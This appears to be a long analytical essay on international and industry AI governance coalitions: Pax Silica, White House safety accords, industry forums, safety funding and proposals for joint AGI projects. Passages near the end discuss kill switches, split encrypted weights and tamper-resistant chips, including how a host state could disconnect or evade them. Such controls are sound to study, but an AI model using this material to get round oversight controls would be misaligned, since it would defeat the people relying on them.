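China also has leverage from goods it has not tied to the new organisation. It processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of the permanent magnets, according to estimates in Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. It has suspended some of its export controls on these materials, but only until January 2027. Many of Pax Silica's members therefore depend on both China and the United States, and reducing one dependence may increase the other.

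The Chinese organisation has even less of a record on AI safety than Pax Silica. The nearest thing to joint testing came from a Chinese research academy, which in July invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. That initiative is separate from the new organisation and is still only an invitation.

### How far the sponsor sets the agenda

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, with no publicly reported departures. Supporters of a club good can cite this growth, but membership has required almost nothing so far, so the numbers don't show how many members would stay if the United States asked much more of them. In the experiments in Jena, the threat of exclusion raised contributions because the group's pot was worth having, whereas Pax Silica's members don't yet know what benefits they will get.

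There is better evidence that the sponsor sets the agenda. In a statement from the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That was already American policy. Some signers may have held the same view, since many governments had become less supportive of regulation by then, but an American-led supply-chain group was a convenient place to get their agreement in writing.

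The San Francisco Declaration also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, in its main text. A footnote explains that for some participants the term refers to artificial intelligence.

XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that Helberg presents the coalition as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. He thinks the Compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" encourages countries to invest in inefficient duplicates of what already exists. He has a point about cost, since few countries could build frontier AI well. But the duplicates he considers wasteful also give members an alternative to the sponsor's technology, which limits how much the sponsor can take from them.

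Critics in Europe see this as the purpose. In infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, Benjamin Bürbaumer, a political scientist in Bordeaux, describes Pax Silica as an American attempt to secure the entire AI value chain, from raw materials to customers. Helberg has been fairly open about the commercial aim. He said at the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default". He also said that the United States' opponents use dependency "as a leash". Some allies now have the same worry about the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* finds that fear of an American "kill switch" is pushing Europeans and others towards systems of their own.

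### Members with scarce inputs

Some members supply things the sponsor needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the company as a bottleneck in the supply chain. When the Biden administration restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, it coordinated the controls with the Netherlands and Japan.

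The earlier bargaining example shows what a scarce input is worth. Sponsor S could make 60 with either member, A or B, and 100 with both. Suppose that A now makes a machine nobody can do without, so that S and B produce nothing unless A joins them. The Shapley value, the fairness standard used earlier, changes as follows:

| | A is replaceable | A is indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| S | 53.3 | 43.3 |
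| A | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| B | 23.3 | 13.3 |

A's fair share now equals the sponsor's, but only half of A's gain comes from S, and the rest comes from B. If this carries over, Dutch leverage does not help a member such as Panama or Costa Rica, and might leave it worse off. The minimum S can receive in a stable division also falls from 20 to 0, because S and A each need the other and the theory does not determine how they will divide the gain.

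The Dutch have used their position cautiously. For Pax Silica's first six months they attended as a partner but did not join, despite repeated American approaches. They signed in June 2026, and neither side has announced any American concession in return. Japan has similar strengths in chipmaking but has signed both declarations, so any bargaining it does takes place in private.

ASML cannot freely withhold its machines either. It earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe and sells its most advanced machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Cutting off American customers would hurt ASML badly. The Elcano Royal Institute also says that the lack of a common chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining power.

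In December 2026 the US Congress was adding the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill. The act would further restrict ASML from selling some older machines to Chinese customers and servicing them. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. The outcome will test Dutch leverage better than any signing ceremony, because the act would cost ASML sales.

Europe is trying to develop alternatives to American technology. On 3 December, eight companies, including ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, announced joint work on computing capacity and chip design. According to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe had seen both the United States and China restrict access to advanced technology. Another eighty companies presented projects worth a total of just over €3 billion, less than a tenth of what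 OpenAI alone had committed to computing for 2026. Europe won't be able to replace American suppliers soon on that budget, but even a partial substitute could help it negotiate better terms.

A member with a scarce input could demand safety conditions, such as access for independent testers, in return for its cooperation. There is little sign that any has tried. The Dutch government signed the Paris Call, but its public dispute with Washington is about ASML's sales to China.

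## Industry coalitions funded by companies or convened by the White House

The leading American AI developers are in much the same position as ASML, since nobody can test their unreleased models without their cooperation. In 2023 and 2026, the US government brought these companies together to make voluntary safety promises, giving them political cover but no money. In other coalitions, the companies provide the funding, which makes them the sponsors.

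### The 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023, leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight principles at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested both internally and by outsiders and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024.

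The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered much the same issues. Congress never passed such a law. President Trump scrapped Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* That order had required companies to share safety test results with the government. The commitments were a separate document, so the new administration did not need to cancel them, but it had little interest in whether companies kept them.

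*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero, so these figures probably understate what companies did. They also don't show whether companies did less after Biden left office.

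### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The second agreement began with the companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson when they sat together at a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026. Zuckerberg then proposed common principles to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped recruit companies, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). This account comes from the news site Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), which cites an unnamed source for the dinner's role.

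Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways
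- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Both companies were among the seven original signers in 2023. Of those seven, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed again.

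| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, eventually sixteen | Six |
| Outside checks | External testing of models | An external auditor or evaluator of each company's controls |
| Public reporting | Models' capabilities and limitations | No duty to publish audit results |
| Deadlines | None for the commitments as a whole | None at signing, several set in December 2026 |
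| Penalty | None | None |

Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US Treasury, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the Accord is less detailed than the 2023 commitments. His main objection is to its wording, because the signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. He notes that they use the firmer word "will" only for their regular meetings.

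The text is slightly firmer than this suggests. Near the end, the signers write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company still decides how much monitoring or auditing is enough. Business Standard points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could therefore reach conclusions that nobody can compare, a problem the Network ran into in its first joint test.

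The signers may have given up very little. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, argues that they already had all four layers and had spent September calling for stricter rules than the accord's. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* says only that some of the steps match existing practices or earlier promises. An audit can still add something if the auditor is more skilled or more independent than the people who did the work before. But PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies need not publish the results, so outsiders may never find out. OpenAI and Anthropic promised more openness six weeks later when they signed the Paris Call.

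AI Central also suspects regulatory capture. The signers wrote that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time". If Congress did, large companies would already comply, while smaller developers would have to build the same teams and committees from scratch. This could happen even if every signer sincerely wanted safer models. The objection would be stronger if the rules applied to small developers whose models pose little risk, but the Accord is too short to show whether they would.

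### The December deadlines

The Accord became more concrete on 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. Reuters reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

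A roadmap for the technical controls is also promised by 31 December. According to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), these controls will monitor models in "critical areas", including cybersecurity and biosecurity. Those areas had still not been fully defined the day after the statement, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026).

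It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, so missing the first deadline would be conspicuous. The quality of the audit is less certain. Companies can hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, so the auditors would start without an agreed standard to check against. Each company also seems free to choose its own auditor. If it also pays the auditor, it has the same leverage that a sponsor has over a dependent member, because it can switch auditors after a critical report.

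### If the president lost interest

Trump's support for AI oversight has already changed abruptly. In May 2026 he dropped an executive order on the day he was due to sign it, Gulf News reports. The order would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their release. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called that morning to object. The Washington Post reported that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also called, but Musk and Meta denied influencing the decision.

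On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing AI models before release. Ten days later his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its Fable 5 model, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes' notice, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access after nineteen days, once it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

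This was far stronger leverage than anything in the Accord. An administration that wanted the companies to keep their promises could threaten to use export controls again, but it could also forget the promises and use the same threat for something else. Companies cannot easily tell what would satisfy it. After a White House meeting in August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had kept its rules for reviewing models private. That secrecy prompted Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which argued that Congress needed to see the rules to write its own.

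Some officials are now responsible for the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force and runs a working group on the Accord with the national cyber director. The task force has 120 days from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, so its work ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines. Unless Trump extends that work, the task force will have little time to deal with a company that misses them.

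Presidential support also affects whether the companies feel safe meeting. Competitors who agree to slow down or follow common standards may break antitrust law. Martin thinks Trump's signature could signal that federal antitrust officials would not enforce the law against them, though it is unclear whether Trump meant this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development. If the White House stopped supporting the meetings, the companies' lawyers might advise them to stop attending.

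### Consumer protection and state law

Consumer law could still hold companies to their voluntary commitments after a president loses interest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers, even a voluntary one. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) made this argument four days after the first White House signing. The FTC had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow two voluntary programmes for handling Europeans' data. Vague wording protects a company only partly, because the FTC judges the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer.

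Consumer law can punish a company for pretending to comply with the Accord, but it can't make the company stay. If a signer told customers that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had not hired one, the statement would be false and the FTC would have a fairly simple case. If the signer had hired an auditor that did very little, the FTC would need to show that customers had reasonably expected more. If the signer openly announced that it was leaving the Accord, there would probably be no deception.

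The FTC is also not independent of the coalition's sponsor in practice. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of Trump's task force. His agency has opened an investigation of leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), so he is evidently willing to confront them. But in its 2025 AI plan, the administration told the FTC to review past cases and make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. A broken promise about audits would fit better with the false-claims cases.

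State governments have almost the same powers over deceptive statements, and no president can order a state attorney general to drop a case. States have also begun to require some of what the Accord only recommends. Crowell & Moring mentions safety audits in Illinois and a California process for approving AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, contains many of the same principles. These laws would keep audits going whatever happened to the Accord, but Congress could pass a weaker federal law that overrides them.

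Without legal pressure, a company will mainly do the safety work that pays. Martin expects companies to move money from capabilities to safety only if the next dollar earns as much there. He cites Anthropic's leaked share-sale filing, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. A company with such losses might still pay for audits that reassure customers or investors, just as the allies Olson and Zeckhauser studied paid for forces that served their own purposes. Any one company gains less from common standards, so the meetings to write them are probably the part of the Accord that depends most on the president.

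### The Partnership on AI

Companies began funding their own coalitions several years before the first White House signing. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The partnership was meant to bring companies together with universities and campaign groups to study AI's effects and agree on good practice.

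The companies provided the initial funding but gave half the board seats to people from outside the industry, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation. Either half could block a proposal by voting together, which was more protection than most sponsors offer. But the board controlled only the Partnership, so outside directors had no vote on what Google or Facebook did with their own products.

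The Partnership grew to about a hundred members. In 2019 it published a report criticizing the software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It launched a public database of AI incidents the following year, and in 2023 it issued guidance on releasing large models safely. The founders probably found the court report easy to accept, since their profits did not depend on selling such software.

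Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now had also come to support a complete ban on facial recognition and similar tools that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership was unlikely to adopt that position because some of the companies that funded it developed such tools.

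The complaint fits hollowing or capture fairly well, but it is one member's judgement. Nobody can observe how the companies would have behaved without the Partnership, and a forum can be useful for exchanging ideas even if it changes no company's policy. In 2020 the Partnership lost both one of its most demanding critics and Baidu, the only large Chinese company to have joined.

### The Frontier Model Forum

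Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a narrower group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, five days after the White House signing. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, and the founders planned an executive board to lead the work. Campaign groups and universities can advise the Forum or receive grants, but they don't share control equally with companies, as they did on the Partnership's board.

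This makes a resignation like Access Now's unlikely, because critics do not join. It also lets members discuss things they would not tell a wider group. In March 2025, members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This information is a club good, available only to members. Outsiders benefit if a company fixes a dangerous flaw after a competitor warns it, but they cannot tell how often this happens.

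The Forum does not depend on a single sponsor. If one of its six rich companies left, the others could easily cover its dues but could not replace information that only it had. The greater danger is that they all change their minds about supporting it at the same time, since they face the same competition and the same investors. Splitting seats evenly between industry and outsiders, as the Partnership does, would offer some protection, but companies might then share less information.

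The Forum's members also helped set up the AI Safety Fund, one of the donors at the Network's launch. The fund began with a little over $10 million for independent research. OpenAI plans to spend roughly that much on computing every two hours in 2026. The companies could therefore afford to give far more, but cost alone is unlikely to end their support because stopping would save them so little.

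### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

A sponsor can try to reassure others by giving up control of money in advance. Meta, then called Facebook, did this for its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review its decisions to remove or keep posts. In 2019 it committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, which pays the board's members and staff. Meta added $150 million in 2022.

The trust protects the board from retaliation by its sponsor in the short run. If the board overturns a decision that Meta cares about, Meta cannot take back money it has already paid in or stop a particular member's salary. The trustees approve the budget, and only they can remove a board member. The money is also not earmarked for particular cases.

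But Meta chose the first trustees, and it decides whether to add money to the trust when it runs low. The first payment was supposed to last about six years, but Meta added more after less than three. A board that will need more money has some reason to avoid offending the company that might provide it. That pressure grows as the balance falls, so a trust can protect a board much less in its sixth year than in its second.

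Meta also kept control of most important decisions. It must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on general policy. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. The trust's money was still secure, but the board had no say in the changes.

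A similar trust could pay an AI safety coalition's evaluators for several years after a sponsor lost interest. It could not hold models that don't exist yet, so the developer would have to agree separately to provide them. Preventing the developer from withdrawing that promise would be much harder than preventing a sponsor from withdrawing money already in the trust.

### What happened when FTX failed

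A sponsor can disappear quickly, as safety researchers learned when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million to AI safety, preventing pandemics and other causes. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing, and warned that the fund would probably not be able to pay many of the grants it had promised.

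Some grantees had hired people or turned down other money because the Future Fund had promised them grants. Others had already received their grants but risked losing them, because American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to try to recover certain payments from the previous two years. The Future Fund was nine months old, so all of its grants fell within that period.

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX, and FTX's bankruptcy estate went to court in 2023 for information about the payments. The estate also sought about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and a conference venue for AI safety researchers. Effective Ventures,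 a charity that housed several related projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, roughly what it had received from FTX in 2022.

Anthropic, by contrast, kept the roughly $500 million that FTX and its sister company had invested in it earlier that year. They had received shares in return, which the estate sold in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. The estate has more reason to ask for a grant back, because a grant leaves it with nothing to sell.

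Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, invited grantees affected by FTX's collapse to apply for support, but it could not simply replace FTX. It paused most new grants of this kind while it worked out how much less money the field would have, and later became more selective. Meta's share price had fallen by well over half that year, which reduced Moskovitz's fortune. The two largest donors had both made their money in technology, and their wealth fell at the same time.

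### How concentrated safety funding is

The failure of FTX left AI safety more dependent on the remaining donor, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and giving in the field, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. His estimate leaves out government funding and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Both add to the total, but a researcher who wants to criticise governments and AI companies can't easily replace a philanthropist's money with theirs.

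A dominant donor can also withdraw support while it still has plenty of money. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported, including work on whether digital minds could have experiences that matter morally. It also stopped funding Lightcone, which was already dealing with the FTX estate and had to ask the public for donations. Other donors kept Lightcone open, but it had lost two main funders in two years for unrelated reasons.

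Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has been seeking other donors. New donors would help if they made their own decisions instead of following its advice. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that it would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Even a small part of that would exceed everything the Future Fund promised. But most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so researchers who took its money to test OpenAI's models would depend on a donor that could lose money because of their findings.

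## Proposed rules that limit a sponsor's power

Researchers who take the OpenAI Foundation's money to test OpenAI's models might ask for a contract that stops the foundation from cancelling the grant after a bad result, but the foundation might then fund somebody less demanding. Governments that write a charter for an AI coalition face the same dilemma, because rules strict enough to reassure the members may drive the sponsor away.

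Suppose a coalition would produce benefits worth 100. The sponsor could get 55 by working alone, and the other members could get 20 between them. A charter that guarantees the members anything from 20 to 45 leaves nobody worse off than they would be apart. But members who expect the sponsor to break its promises may want a guarantee of 50 before they commit staff and money, and the sponsor would refuse. If the sponsor's technical lead grows until it could get 85 alone, then even if the members trust it completely, no charter can satisfy both sides.

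### Strategic restraint and informal control

The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state can gain by binding itself. He studied the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of such a war can usually get its way, but it has to threaten or pay other states each time. It can instead accept rules that limit how it uses its power, and in return weaker states agree to an order that the leader has largely designed. Ikenberry calls this *strategic restraint*. The weaker states get some protection from being dominated or abandoned, and the leader gets arrangements that may outlast its lead.

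The weaker states must believe that the leader will follow the rules. Ikenberry thought democracies could more easily earn this trust, because foreigners can see how they make policy and can lobby them. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, replied that the Soviet threat explains Western cooperation after 1945 better than American restraint does. The recent American withdrawals from the WHO and the Paris Agreement also show a weakness in Ikenberry's argument, since an election can replace the government that made the promise.

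Randall Stone is more doubtful about written rules. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), he argued that weaker states can leave or refuse to join an organisation that the leader runs openly. The leader therefore gives them more formal votes than its power would suggest, but keeps informal ways to override the usual procedure when an issue matters a lot to it. The other states tolerate this because they would lose more if the leader left, and the leader uses its informal control sparingly because they can leave too.

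Stone's best-known example is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. The United States has had about 17% of the votes, enough to block changes that need 85% but far short of a majority. Stone nevertheless found that American officials could influence the terms of loans to countries that mattered to them.

A sponsor would have many ways to control an AI coalition informally. Even if every testing institute had one vote, the sponsor could still decide which models the institutes received, how late they received them, and whether the developer's engineers answered questions about them. The US government used export law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, and no vote in the Network could have stopped it. A sponsor will therefore have at least as much influence as a charter's voting rules give it.

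### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill describes one possible bargain in detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Several governments would jointly pay one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training runs outside the project. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are concrete enough to check.

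The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% in total. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes.

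Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States would decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. MacAskill's list of these includes which values developers train the AI to follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The United States could block any decision, because everyone else together would hold at most 48% of the votes, but any four other founders could also block a major one. Budgets aren't on the list, so the United States could set them without anyone's agreement, which it could not do even in Intelsat's early years.

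The Shapley value from the earlier bargaining example can also measure voting power. If the nine founders declare their support for a proposal one at a time, a founder's voting power is the fraction of all possible orders in which its support makes the proposal pass. The results depend heavily on whether "two-thirds" refers to all shares or only to voting shares, which MacAskill doesn't specify. The table assumes that only the founders have bought shares so far, and that the countries with the free 10% do not vote.

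| Decision | Who has to agree | American voting power | Each other founder's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States | 100% | 0% |
| Major, with two-thirds of voting shares and six founders | The United States and any five others | 44% | 7% |
| Major, with two-thirds of all shares and six founders | All nine founders | 11% | 11% |
| Major, with two-thirds of voting shares and no count of founders | The United States | 100% | 0% |

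In the third row, the founders together hold 67% of all shares, barely more than two-thirds, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point can block a decision. In the other two rows for major decisions, the United States holds 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78%, and passes the two-thirds test by itself, so only the count of founders restrains it.

The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves out that count. The omission may be a slip, but it could give the United States control over every major decision, including amendments to the treaty. The American share of the votes also depends on who buys the remaining 23% of shares. It would stay at 78% if companies bought them, but fall to 58% if other countries bought them all, and the United States would then need allies to reach two-thirds.

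MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to this project because it would spread the cost, attract foreign talent and secure the country's supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build their own AI. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe AGI is close. He advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, so they can bargain as a bloc.

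The treaty would be interim, like Intelsat's first treaty. Members would have to replace it within five years of AGI arriving, or by 2045 if that came first. The delay before renegotiation helped Europe at Intelsat, but under MacAskill's plan, a project that the United States largely controls might already have AGI when the talks began. The other founders would then have much less to offer or withhold.

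### Whether kill switches would restrain the host

MacAskill adds two safeguards to the voting rules, both meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. He would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founders could use. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

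Cryptographers can split a key so that any six of nine parts recover it and any five reveal nothing. This would protect a stored model fairly well. But a model has to be decrypted to run, at least inside the chips, so an American data centre running it would have a complete copy, and the protection would then depend on the hardware.

In *Part III* of their series on hardware controls for AI, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips with an extra processor that checks whether a computation follows agreed rules, inside a tamper-resistant case. They doubt that anyone could fully trust the case without inspections. They also note that a thief might need to break into only one device to extract a model. A host government that controlled the building, the guards and half of the project's chips would have many opportunities to attempt this.

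A simple switch has a similar weakness, since the host could disconnect it. An expiring licence would be harder to evade, because the chips would stop unless they regularly received new permission. The host would have to defeat the mechanism in the chips instead of cutting a cable.

The founders would still have to decide who could refuse permission. If any one founder could, a government with a trade grievance could shut down the whole project. Aarne and Petrie discuss the opposite rule, under which a chip keeps running if any one of several major states permits it. This would prevent abuse by a single state, but it would also let the United States license its own chips during a takeover. A six-of-nine rule would be a compromise and would match the rule for decrypting the weights.

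Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to examine when a state would break an AI agreement to gain a lead. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state with a 75% chance of winning if it defects first would gain by defecting only if the risk of catastrophe were below about 11%, since 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.89 is roughly 1. With a 90% chance of winning, it would gain if the risk were below about 26%.

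Kill switches and split weights can discourage a takeover if they lower the host's chance of winning, perhaps by forcing it to retrain the model, which could take months. However, the developers would probably be American companies, so the host would still have the engineers who knew how to do that. The safeguards therefore look stronger against a secret or hasty takeover than against a government willing to act openly and wait.

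### An American partnership with its allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies that would place fewer limits on the United States as sponsor. He expects that the United States would make decisions after consulting the others, because formal votes could cause deadlock or let the other members outvote it. American security agencies would protect the data centres, which would be in the United States. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get limited access to the technology, while the United States has first access to the most advanced capabilities.

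Allies would have what Belfield calls "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, object later and leave if they were still unhappy. If the United States shut them out, they could threaten to build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy from several countries. Belfield considers this a distinctly second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence.

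The right to leave would protect allies best while the United States still needed their money and equipment. Once the allies had paid for a working data centre on American soil, any ally that left would mainly lose its own access. Under MacAskill's plan, the other founders would at least keep some of the data centres.

Belfield ranks an allied project against a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and they fit the dilemma, because the project with the most outside checks is also the hardest to get the sponsor to join.

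### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and monitor smaller ones. An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and at first its only members would be the United States and China.

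The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Monitored training runs in any country would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body and could dismiss them. Only Council members would fund the regular budget.

This would create two sponsors, the United States and China, that could restrain each other. It would do much less to restrain them jointly, because the other parties would have no vote unless the Council invited them in. If the two countries agreed on terms, everyone else would have to accept them or leave. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council reflects where power in AI lies and that fewer decision-makers could respond faster.

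Deadlock would do less damage here than in a project to build AI, because if the two governments disagreed about raising the limit on training, the existing limit would stay in force. Deadlock would be a greater problem if the limit had to come down quickly. The head of the technical body could lower it at once for security reasons, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

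If either government left, the treaty would lose one of its two funders and probably its purpose, because neither would want to stop while the other kept advancing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### A coalition of democracies and its critics

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different coalition, in which democracies would work together on AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would share supply chains, deny adversaries access and tighten controls on chip exports. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models after independent tests.

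In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) agrees that governments need such powers but objects to the closed membership. A biological weapon or an out-of-control AI system would threaten people in every country, so inspectors also need to see what is happening outside the coalition. Countries are also less likely to follow rules they had no part in writing. Ryan complains that developing countries appear in the essay only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out. He would rather start a process on verification in the UN General Assembly and design inspections that work between rivals, as nuclear inspections do.

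Ryan's critique is about excluded countries, but members of the coalition could have a problem too, because the United States would have much the same leverage over them that it has in Pax Silica unless they also agreed on how to make decisions.

A broader institution might give the sponsor less control and more reason to leave. Ryan describes how negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the treaty against biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. That seems sensible, but a good design would not have been enough if the United States objected to inspections in principle.

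### Coalitions of middle powers

Some proposals call for middle powers to organise first and then put pressure on the United States. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that this cannot work because no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. In his view, AI is too polarising and too strategically important, and resisting foreign pressure is an easy way to win support at home. He makes the same objection to an international ban on superintelligence.

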